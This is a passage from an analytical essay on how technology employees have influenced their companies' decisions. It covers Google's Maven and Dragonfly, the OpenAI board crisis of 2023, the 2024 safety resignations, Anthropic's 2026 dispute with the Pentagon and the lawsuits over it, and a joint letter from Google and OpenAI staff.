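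In August 2018 the press revealed that Google was secretly building Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. About 1,400 employees signed a protest letter demanding enough information to judge the ethics of their own work. Two of them complained in an email, which Belfield quotes, that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Google's privacy reviewers objected that Dragonfly had bypassed them, and the project's engineers then lost access to Chinese search data they relied on. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated Dragonfly.

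Staff probably contributed to that result, but members of Congress from both parties and human rights groups also attacked the project, and Google would have needed the Chinese government's permission to launch. The evidence that staff caused the decision is weaker than for Maven.

Employees at Microsoft and Amazon had less success. In June 2018, Microsoft staff asked the company to stop working for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that detains and deports immigrants, while the Trump administration was separating migrant families at the border. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied that the agency used Microsoft's products for email, calendars and documents, and the company kept the contract. In February 2019, another group objected to a contract worth up to $480 million to supply the army with augmented-reality headsets for combat. Nadella refused again, saying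 Microsoft shouldn't withhold technology from the institutions of an elected government.

Amazon employees wrote to Jeff Bezos in June 2018, asking him to stop selling the company's face recognition software, Rekognition, to the police. Amazon went on selling it. The company suspended police use in June 2020, two years after the letter and during nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so the letter can't explain the timing.

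Google staff tried another petition that same month, asking Pichai to stop selling to police departments. Management refused, and a spokeswoman told Fortune (2020) that products such as Gmail and Google Cloud would "remain available for governments and local authorities". The employer and the tactic were the same as in 2018, so Google's open culture and old motto can't fully explain why employees won on Maven.

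Google was new to defence work, so it had less established business to lose by giving in to staff than Amazon or Microsoft would have had. Amazon already had a $600 million contract with the CIA, according to iTWire, and both Amazon and Microsoft held certificates for secret data that Google lacked.

The breadth of the demand also seems to have mattered. Maven and Dragonfly were separate projects that Google could end without affecting its other work. To satisfy the petitions about immigration enforcement and the police, Microsoft and Google would have had to deny ordinary office software to a public agency, and then explain why other agencies could keep it. But a narrow demand wasn't enough to guarantee success, since the army headsets were also a single project and Microsoft kept them.

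None of the Microsoft or Amazon letters came close to 4,000 employee signatures, and neither company faced a known refusal like that of the nine engineers. In April 2018 an outside group, the Tech Workers Coalition, an organisation of technology employees, petitioned Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon to avoid Defense Department contracts. *Tech workers revolt*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported 199 signatures in the petition's early days. There are too few cases to tell how much the number of protesters mattered independently of the money.

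Google's two retreats differ from every refusal in that Google gave up only business it hoped to have. It completed the Maven contract and dropped only the renewal, and Dragonfly had no users. In the refusals, the army had already awarded Microsoft the headset contract, and the office software and Rekognition were already on sale. Staff may therefore have their best chance before a company signs a contract or launches a product, but they can act then only if they know what the company is planning.

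It has become harder for Google employees to learn about military contracts. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former employee who resigned over Maven says the company has since shut down many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Staff first learned about Maven through such channels, when the contract was already five months old.

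## Leaving, together and one by one: OpenAI and its staff

About a dozen people resigned from Google over Project Maven without much visible effect on the company. In November 2023, almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign together, and the board reversed the decision they objected to within days, so very few of them had to leave.

Staff who threaten to leave together say they will go unless the company changes a decision, and they stay if it does. A person who leaves alone usually sets no condition, because she has made up her mind by the time the company hears of it. A collective departure is also more disruptive. When one engineer leaves, her colleagues can cover for her until the company finds a replacement, but if they leave too, nobody can cover for them or train the newcomers.

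### Five days in November 2023

At the time, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and owed its duties to the mission, not to investors. On 16 November, four directors signed a document dismissing Sam Altman, the chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the independent directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The next day they announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

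Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and setting executives against each other. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with him (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). Toner later testified that the directors had no single reason for removing Altman, and described a pattern of behaviour that included resisting the board's oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

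The staff knew almost none of this. Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues reported that employees had been arguing about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. At a meeting after the dismissal, at least two of them asked Sutskever whether the dismissal was a "coup" or "hostile takeover". Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected staff to feel strongly either way.

Over the weekend, investors tried to bring Altman back, and the board replaced Murati, its first choice as interim chief executive, with an outsider, Emmett Shear. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered to hire Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. On Monday 20 November, employees wrote to the board that its conduct had undermined the mission and the company. They threatened to join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. By that night 747 of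 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever was among them. The board held out through Monday but agreed to Altman's return late on Tuesday, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

### Why the threat was credible

Other companies were willing to hire OpenAI's staff. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that within 24 hours his company had completed the legal work for a subsidiary to employ them. He also testified that Microsoft had estimated that hiring Altman and his team would cost nearly $25 billion, The American Bazaar reported. Salesforce, another software company, offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, according to Fortune (2023).

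Near unanimity also reduced how much money each person stood to lose by leaving. Suppose an engineer could sell her OpenAI shares for $3 million if the company survived. If she left alone, she might give up much of that money. But if 97% of her colleagues left, her shares would be worth very little even if she stayed, so she would lose almost nothing by going with them. If only a few people had signed, each would have had a strong reason to back out, and the threat could have collapsed.

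The signatories said they would leave imminently, so the board had no time to recruit replacements or persuade people one by one. The signatories also had little time to reconsider.

Many of the employees who signed the letter may not have meant to leave. Business Insider later spoke to current and former employees, and Wccftech's summary of its report said that the move to Microsoft was a bluff and that some people had felt pressure to sign. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) added that staff considered Microsoft bureaucratic and feared losing money by moving there. But the directors had to act on what they could see at the time. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" and made the threat of a mass departure much more credible, according to California Insider. Her account is unusually direct evidence that the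 threat constrained the board, because she was one of the people who made the decision.

The board was under other pressure besides the employees' letter. The directors had talked about Altman's return before they received it, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power. Most of OpenAI's executives were also on the staff's side, whereas the Google employees who opposed Maven had to organise against theirs. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes text messages in which Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the letter. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against him, was its first signatory.

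### Did staff defend the mission or their shares?

OpenAI's board existed to put the mission ahead of profit, and the employees forced it to reverse its decision to dismiss Altman, which it had called the only way to "advance and defend the mission". They may have done so because they thought the board was wrong about the mission, or because the dismissal threatened the value of their shares.

The signatories appealed to the mission. They had some reason to distrust the board, which had accused Altman of dishonesty without giving examples. Murati could have told them more, but Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in letting her team know how much she had influenced the decision. Sutskever, who knew the evidence, later called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

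Staff and directors also disagreed about what the mission required. Sutskever testified that at a meeting after the dismissal, executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he didn't think OpenAI was in them. An employee who believed that humanity was safer with OpenAI than without it could have signed the letter for the sake of the mission.

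The signatories' threat to join Microsoft fits poorly with this reading. Microsoft was an ordinary profit-seeking company, and its new subsidiary would have had much the same researchers without a nonprofit board above them. Moving there would have been an odd choice for people who mainly wanted to keep AI under a charity's control. The threat also meant that the directors might not even slow the work down by standing firm.

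The financial evidence is strong. OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, at a valuation of $86 billion. An earlier sale that year had valued the company at $29 billion, so shares worth $1 million then would fetch about $3 million in the new sale. Fortune (2023) described the sale "as good as dead" without Altman. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the Harvard Law Review chapter, cites reports that some investors were considering valuing the shares at zero. The sale was on again once Altman was back, Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. It closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion.

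Sutskever doesn't fit easily with the financial reading. He testified that he wasn't worried about his equity that weekend and that he signed to save the company. He still had a large financial interest in OpenAI when he said this, worth about $7 billion by 2026, so his denial alone is weak evidence. But he had earlier put his own stake at risk by voting to dismiss Altman, though he may not have realised how great the risk was, because he hadn't foreseen the revolt.

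The letter doesn't show whether employees were protecting the mission or their money, because keeping OpenAI together served both. A better test is a decision that threatens the mission but promises to make the shares more valuable. OpenAI made such a decision in December 2024, when it announced a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control and made it easier to raise money. Current employees didn't mount a comparable public revolt. Some probably thought the plan was good for the mission, and others may have objected in private. Even so, the contrast suggests that in 2023 concern for the mission would not have united 97% of the staff if it had conflicted with their financial interests.

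### Amoral drift

Legal scholars use the term "amoral drift" for the process by which a company gradually gives up its social purpose under pressure to make money. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term in 2017 to describe this process in a company with many small shareholders, most of whom would rather it behaved well.

Suppose the company's shares trade at $100. A bidder offers $110 because it plans to increase profits by cutting pollution controls. A shareholder with one vote in a million dislikes the plan, but her refusal is very unlikely to stop it, so she doesn't feel responsible for the result and takes the extra $10. If most shareholders reason this way, the bidder gets the company. Directors who want to keep their jobs may anticipate such a bid and cut the controls themselves. Hart and Zingales add that drift can occur without a bidder, because many directors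 believe the law requires them to maximise the value of the shares.

Hart and Zingales suggested that founders could protect a company's purpose by taking power away from ordinary shareholders. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor, first applied their idea to AI companies after the OpenAI crisis. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* goes further, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people because the greater threat came from superstakeholders, such as employees with a lot of stock. It says these employees gain if a risky product succeeds, as investors do, but can also bring the company to a halt by leaving. Employees on a fixed salary would have more reason to prefer caution, since they would gain little from a success and could lose their jobs in a failure.

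The letter resembled the takeover bid in one way. The six-hundredth person to sign had little effect on whether Altman returned, so she didn't need to feel responsible for overruling the board. But she had a lot to lose if the letter failed.

The chapter acknowledges that its account of the staff's motives is speculative. It infers a financial motive largely from the incentives, which would have been the same if every signatory had been sincere. The board also dismissed Altman mainly over his honesty, not because he had insisted on a particular product, so his return was not in itself a choice of profit over safety. Later events are better evidence of drift. People mostly from senior positions in government and technology replaced the safety-minded directors, and a year later OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control.

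The chapter suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety targets and fewer if it doesn't. But these awards typically depend on results over three years, while the worst effects of a researcher's work might appear much later. Few people would accept a job that made them wait decades for their pay so that it could reflect those effects.

### The group that founded Anthropic

OpenAI had already lost a group of senior people who disagreed with its leaders. Seven of them founded Anthropic in 2021 and promised to put safety first. They included Dario Amodei, who had led much of OpenAI's research, and his sister Daniela.

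The split involved power as well as principle. In his memo, Sutskever wrote that Dario Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and he criticised Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these demands. Sutskever testified that he didn't know the exact conditions but thought them unfair. He was not neutral, as the memo lists him and Brockman as Amodei's opponents in the dispute.

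The departures didn't make OpenAI more cautious. It released ChatGPT in November 2022 and within months took a further $10 billion from Microsoft. Anthropic's founders had gained control over their own company but lost most of their influence over OpenAI.

### The resignations of 2024

In July 2023, OpenAI created a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Its leaders, Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024.

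Leike explained his departure on X, writing that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, that his team had struggled to get enough computing power, and that safety had come second to attractive products. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. Sutskever's departure is harder to count as a protest. Asked under oath why he left, he said that he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company, and he then founded Safe Superintelligence.

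OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. With the leaders' departure, the company's safety work lost a separate team as well as two prominent advocates. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month.

Eleven days after Leike's posts, OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee, which can now halt a release. The timing suggests that the resignations and the bad publicity contributed, but OpenAI had just begun training its next flagship model, which gave it another reason to review its safeguards. Altman was a member of the committee until September, so at first it was not independent of the management that Leike had criticised. If the departures helped to create the committee, they changed the company's procedures, but they are not known to have reversed any decision about a product.

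### What happens to the people who stay

When shippers left the Nigerian railways in Hirschman's example, the railways lost the customers who had complained. Resignations can similarly reduce the share of a company's staff who object to its decisions. Suppose 200 of 1,000 employees object to a decision and half of them resign. The objectors' share falls from 20% to about 11%, or 100 of 900 employees. If another controversy leads half of the remaining objectors to leave, their share falls to about 6%, or 50 of 850.

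Recruitment can slow this decline or make it permanent. If the company fills the first 100 vacancies with people as likely to object as the original staff, 20 of them will object, and the share recovers only to 12%. If the decision has put such people off and just 5% of recruits object, the share falls to 10.5%. All of this can happen without managers purging their critics.

OpenAI may have lost more than the headcount suggests when Anthropic's seven founders left, because they had been among its leaders. They would have made up less than 1% of its staff in 2023, so their numbers alone can't explain why 97% signed the letter. But if Dario Amodei had still been there, the board might have had a successor whom many researchers already followed, and the staff might have split between him and Altman.

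The first of three replies to this argument is that people who leave can create a rival, which may have more influence on their old employer than they had as its staff. Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI, offered safety-minded researchers another place to work and competed with OpenAI for customers. Sutskever testified that on the weekend after Altman's dismissal, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know which side had suggested it. The other directors were much more open to the idea than he was, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended.

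A rival can also undermine its founders' aims, because if they left over the old company's speed, their competition may lead it to move even faster. Their departure then reduces risk only if the benefit of spreading the new company's better practices outweighs the harm of speeding up everyone's development. OpenAI's behaviour after 2021 doesn't show which effect was larger, since it might have released ChatGPT just as quickly without Anthropic.

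People who leave can also inform the public, although OpenAI's exit agreements once discouraged this. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which they accused of betraying the mission that had first attracted them (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). Less than two weeks later, former staff joined prominent AI researchers in an open letter against the planned restructuring, according to Fortune. OpenAI later dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control. The state attorneys general who could have challenged the plan in court had much more direct power over the result, but former employees could describe from experience what OpenAI had promised when it recruited them.

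Departures can also make later threats to leave more believable. A manager who has seen respected researchers resign on principle has less reason to assume that the next group is bluffing. Murati plainly thought researchers might leave during the crisis of 2023, when she urged Nadella to show public support for the team because it was important not to lose them "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind and Musk.

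However, the people who remain after a wave of resignations have shown they were willing to stay. If 100 of 200 objectors leave over one decision, a manager may reasonably think the other 100 less likely to leave over a similar one. Earlier departures strengthen the remaining employees' threat to quit mainly if the next decision is worse or if leaving has become easier. A researcher who quit OpenAI over safety in 2020 had few comparable places to go, but by 2024 Leike could move to a direct competitor that former colleagues had founded.

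## When management shares the commitment: Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The people who founded Anthropic had disagreed with management at OpenAI before leaving to run their own company. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that they drop two limits on how it could use Claude. They refused, although the government had threatened to punish the company. At Google in 2018, managers had wanted a military contract that many of their staff opposed. Because Anthropic's managers themselves opposed the Pentagon's demand, it is much harder to tell whether staff influenced the decision.

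### Anthropic's military work

Anthropic worked closely with the military before the dispute. Judge Rita Lin summarised the undisputed history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar agreements, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

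Anthropic also relaxed its rules for these customers. It built Claude Gov, a version for national security agencies that refuses fewer requests than the ordinary one. Its terms let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The terms still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivering it. If an officer had broken the rules, Anthropic would probably have found out only by being told.

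### The "any lawful use" clause

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with an "any lawful use" clause, which lets a government use a model for any legal purpose, without limits set by the supplier. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put the clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

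The clause matters most when the law permits something the supplier considers wrong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an example in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department. American agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Officials would struggle to read millions of these records, but an AI system could combine them into a profile of every person. A contract that bans mass domestic surveillance would prohibit this, but one that allows any lawful use would not.

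Amodei accepted partly autonomous weapons and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence, but he didn't consider current AI models reliable enough to control them. He offered to help the Pentagon improve their reliability. Unlike the limit on surveillance, which rested on a political principle, the limit on weapons rested largely on what Claude could do safely, so it might become unnecessary as models improved.

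The Pentagon argued that an elected government should decide how to use its tools within the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. His under secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated with Amodei, cited a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders reportedly said the Pentagon could call them to ask for an exception to a limit. Judge Lin saw this as an offer to relax the rules, but Michael's worry is understandable, because Anthropic could also refuse a request made during an operation.

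By the end, the two sides may have disagreed over only a few words. Lovely quotes a leaked memo in which Amodei told staff that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's current terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". Amodei wrote that this was the one line that exactly matched the surveillance he feared most. His account is one-sided, but it suggests that a small change in wording could have removed much of the protection.

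### Ultimatum and punishment

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that many other suppliers had never raised them. If Anthropic didn't accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and military contractors. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company as a danger to national security and its product as essential to it.

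On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree, and promised to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one. The next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Fortune (2026).

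Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It was narrower than his announcement, and Anthropic argued in a follow-up statement that it could not restrict contractors' dealings with the company on unrelated work. Talks continued. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here", but they never reached a deal.

### The lawsuits

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. In August, Judge Lin in California ruled against the designation made under a 2010 procurement law, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage military systems. The government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them. But she wrote that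 the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

In September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority interpreted the act as requiring a reasonable judgment about risk but not malice by the supplier. The majority relied on two pieces of evidence. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it refused to answer, and Anthropic had described a possible military operation as a breach of its terms.

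Both pieces of evidence look weaker in Judge Lin's account. The refusals she described happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The complaint about an operation, if it is the same one, began when an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a software vendor a question. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in that situation.

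Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). There was no reported decision by early December.

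Contractors who rely on Claude for government work risk legal trouble and disruption until Anthropic wins, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. This complaint went beyond the two limits at issue in February. Meanwhile, other parts of the government had been working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software.

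### Why Anthropic's leaders refused

The refusal has at least three plausible explanations: Anthropic's leaders may have acted on their own convictions, expected to lose staff if they gave way, or wanted the reputation that refusing would bring with customers and recruits. These motives can coexist, but current staff constrained the company only if its leaders would otherwise have accepted the clause.

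Documents from before 26 February would be the best evidence of why Anthropic's leaders refused. A forecast of resignations or a team leader's warning to Amodei would suggest he feared losing staff. Research into how customers would react, or a forecast of job applications, would suggest concern about the company's reputation. The case that the leaders acted from conviction would be strongest if they had refused even though many employees wanted the contract.

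Retention and hiring figures would be limited evidence of why Anthropic's leaders refused. Few resignations after the refusal would fit all three explanations, because staff who supported the limits had no reason to leave. A rise in applications would show that Anthropic had benefited, but its leaders may have refused for other reasons. Resignations at a rival that accepted the clause could show how many people Anthropic might have lost, but not whether its leaders had considered that risk.

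The lawsuits made many private documents public but don't settle why Anthropic refused. The courts examined why the government had punished the company and didn't need to decide that question.

**Conviction.** Amodei's private emails to Michael support this explanation. They began in December, before the press reported the dispute, and gave much the same reasons he later gave in public. In January he wrote that the proposed limits were based on Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail. The Pentagon's terms had also contained both limits from the start. Anthropic said in court that removing them would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", but a company suing the government has a strong incentive to describe itself as principled. Anthropic had also recruited employees by promising to pursue that purpose, so a leader worried about resignations could have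 written the same sentence.

**Reputation.** In the memo that justified the designation, Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for its own public relations. Judge Lin treated that passage as evidence of the government's motive and did not decide whether the accusation was true. Anthropic did gain attention. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, describes a surge in public use of Claude.

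But refusing was a risky way to advertise. Amodei knew about the threats when he refused, and Anthropic later estimated that the full restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred corporate customers told the company they were worried about the designation. The damage was bearable, since Anthropic went public in November, valued at almost $2 trillion, but its leaders couldn't have known in February that it would be.

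**Fear of losing staff.** Amodei's leaked memo is the closest to direct evidence about his relations with employees. In it he explained the surveillance problem, dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" and praised Anthropic for keeping its limits. He may have feared resignations, or he may simply have wanted staff to understand the crisis. He also sent the memo after he had refused the Pentagon. Lovely, who believes AI workers have great power, treats the refusal as a rare case of a company keeping its promise and does not credit staff pressure.

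The last sticking point also doesn't quite fit this explanation. In the 2021 survey of machine learning researchers, far more people strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons than work on surveillance tools. If fear of resignations had determined Amodei's position, he might have been more willing to compromise on surveillance. However, the survey didn't cover mass surveillance of Americans, which Anthropic's employees may have found much more objectionable than surveillance tools in general.

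Fear of losing staff could still have been enough on its own to motivate the refusal. If accepting the clause made each of 100 researchers 20 percentage points more likely to leave, and each departure cost $50 million, the expected loss would be $1 billion, which would justify a refusal that cost up to that amount. These numbers are invented, but a laboratory that depends on its researchers might face losses on that scale.

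The public record suggests that Anthropic's leaders acted out of conviction, but it does not rule out a large role for staff. The leaders hired many employees because they shared the leaders' concerns about AI, so the decision the leaders thought was right was probably also the one most likely to keep those employees. A dispute in which leaders and staff disagreed would provide much better evidence of how much power employees have.

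### How silent staff can make a refusal believable

Staff can strengthen a refusal by acting as a commitment device, even if they never discuss it with management. A commitment device gives someone more to lose by backing down later, so that others believe she won't. For example, a union leader who promises her members that she will not accept a pay rise below 5% can tell the employer that she would lose her job if she agreed to 3%. The promise strengthens her position in the negotiation because it weakens her position with her members.

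A company can make a similar promise to its recruits by pledging never to permit certain uses of its models, and some of them may turn down better-paid jobs to join. If the company broke the pledge, they might leave or work less hard, and later recruits would have less reason to trust it. Permitting those uses would therefore hurt this company more than a rival that had never made the pledge. A customer that understands this should expect the company to refuse, even if no employees sign a petition.

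Suppose a defence ministry offers two AI companies contracts worth $50 million each and threatens either with a $300 million penalty for refusing. Before counting any staff it loses, a company is $350 million better off signing than refusing. The first company would lose staff worth $100 million if it signed, so it signs. The second hired people on a promise not to do such work and would lose staff worth $500 million, so it refuses. If the ministry knows these figures and wants only the software, it does better to offer the second company different terms or buy elsewhere than to threaten it.

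The Pentagon doesn't seem to have been sure that Anthropic would refuse. In its complaint, Anthropic cited press reports that officials had intended the February meeting to intimidate it, which would have made little sense if they were sure of a refusal. Hegseth may not have known how staff would react, or may have thought that the threatened penalty would outweigh any loss of staff for Anthropic.

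Amodei's refusal was easier to believe once he had made it public, because he would have had to explain any retreat to his employees as well as to the press. But Hegseth carried out the threat. He had other suppliers and, if Judge Lin is right, also wanted to make a public example of the company. A commitment device deters an opponent who would be harmed by carrying out the threat and would gain only if the other side gave in, but it does little against one who gains from the punishment itself.

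Such a punishment can also reduce the power of staff at other companies, because their managers now have more reason to fear the government. In a brief supporting Anthropic's request for a rehearing, 17 former national security officials argued that no company could keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

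The mechanism also depends on staff being able to tell when the company breaks its promise. They would notice if Anthropic deleted its ban on mass surveillance from a public policy, but they might not notice if it kept the ban and removed the phrase about bulk data from a contract they were not allowed to read. Amodei told staff about the phrase, which made it harder for him to give it up later.

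### Why the commitment did not keep Anthropic out of classified work

A committed workforce did not deter Anthropic from all military work. Amodei boasted that the company had been the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. According to Lovely, the Pentagon used Claude in classified settings through Project Maven, the programme Google's employees had protested against in 2018. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the contract talks had collapsed.

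This makes sense if staff act on the particular promise that attracted them. Anthropic promised to develop AI responsibly, which is not a promise to refuse military work, and Amodei considers it vital to use AI to defend democracies. Someone who joined in 2025 because she agreed with him would have no reason to resign over intelligence analysis. A person who opposed all military work could have seen the company's partnerships before applying, and might never have joined.

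Leaders can also influence which promises staff expect them to keep. Anthropic's usage policy contained many restrictions, but its leaders gave up most of them in the negotiations and publicly emphasized only two. They have also revised other commitments, including the company's scaling policy, which covers safeguards for more capable models. Staff are more likely to react when management abandons a limit it has called essential than when it drops a clause few of them have read.

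Critics of military AI thought the two surviving limits were too modest. The director of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants to regulate autonomous weapons, called them "a bare minimum of responsible conduct" in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). Employees at rival companies were more supportive, backing Anthropic in a joint letter and later in a court brief. Anthropic kept its limits, but its competitors took over much of the opportunity to supply the Pentagon. By 1 May, eight other technology companies had agreements to supply its classified systems, as Harris and Cho record.

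The limit on autonomous weapons may eventually be a better test of staff power. Amodei has left open the possibility that AI will become reliable enough to control such weapons with proper oversight. If he decides that Claude is reliable enough and offers it to the Pentagon for this use, employees who object to autonomous weapons on principle will have to oppose management.

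## Acting across rival companies: the joint letter and OpenAI's military contract

While Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter urging their companies to refuse them too. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon anyway on 27 February. OpenAI announced tighter limits on surveillance three days later, after complaints from staff, customers and lawyers.

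### Why a company may accept terms it would rather refuse

Rival companies face a coordination problem when they would all do better by acting together but can't rely on each other to do so. Suppose a defence ministry asks two AI companies, A and B, to drop their limits on surveillance. The ministry has no other supplier, so if both refuse, it buys from both with the limits in place, and each gains $40 million. If both accept, they share the work but damage their reputations, and each gains only $10 million. If just one accepts, it gets all the work and gains $60 million, while the ministry punishes the other, which loses $100 million.

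| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A gains $40m, B gains $40m | A loses $100m, B gains $60m |
| **A accepts** | A gains $60m, B loses $100m | A gains $10m, B gains $10m |

If B refuses, A makes $20 million more by accepting. If B accepts, A must accept too or lose $100 million. The same is true for B, so both accept, and each ends up $30 million worse off than if both had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

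Employees can change these figures. Suppose that accepting would now cost either company $30 million in departures and lost effort. A company that accepted alone would make $30 million, less than the $40 million it would make if both refused, so it would no longer gain by undercutting a rival that refused. But if the rival accepted, the company would still do better to accept and lose $20 million than to refuse and lose $100 million. A should therefore refuse only if it is more than about 89% sure that B will. Without the ministry's penalty, a company that refused alone would earn nothing, and both would refuse whatever they expected of each other.

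Employees at both companies have to object. If only company A's staff objected, company B would accept the military work regardless of what A did, and A would have to follow. A letter signed at both companies can show each management that the other faces similar resistance. It can also embarrass an executive who accepts the work when the rival refuses, and it lets employees know they have allies at the other company. Staff have the most power over a company that accepts alone, because they can leave for the one that refused.

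However, employees can't commit their companies to anything by signing a letter. Executives negotiate in private, and either company can sign a contract before the other finds out. A formal agreement between the companies could solve this, but competitors that agree not to supply a customer may violate antitrust law. Even an agreement between two companies may fail if a third will do the work.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

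In the letter, titled "We Will Not Be Divided", the signatories made much the same argument about coordination. They accused the Pentagon of trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The signatories wanted their leaders to "stand together" and keep refusing to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight.

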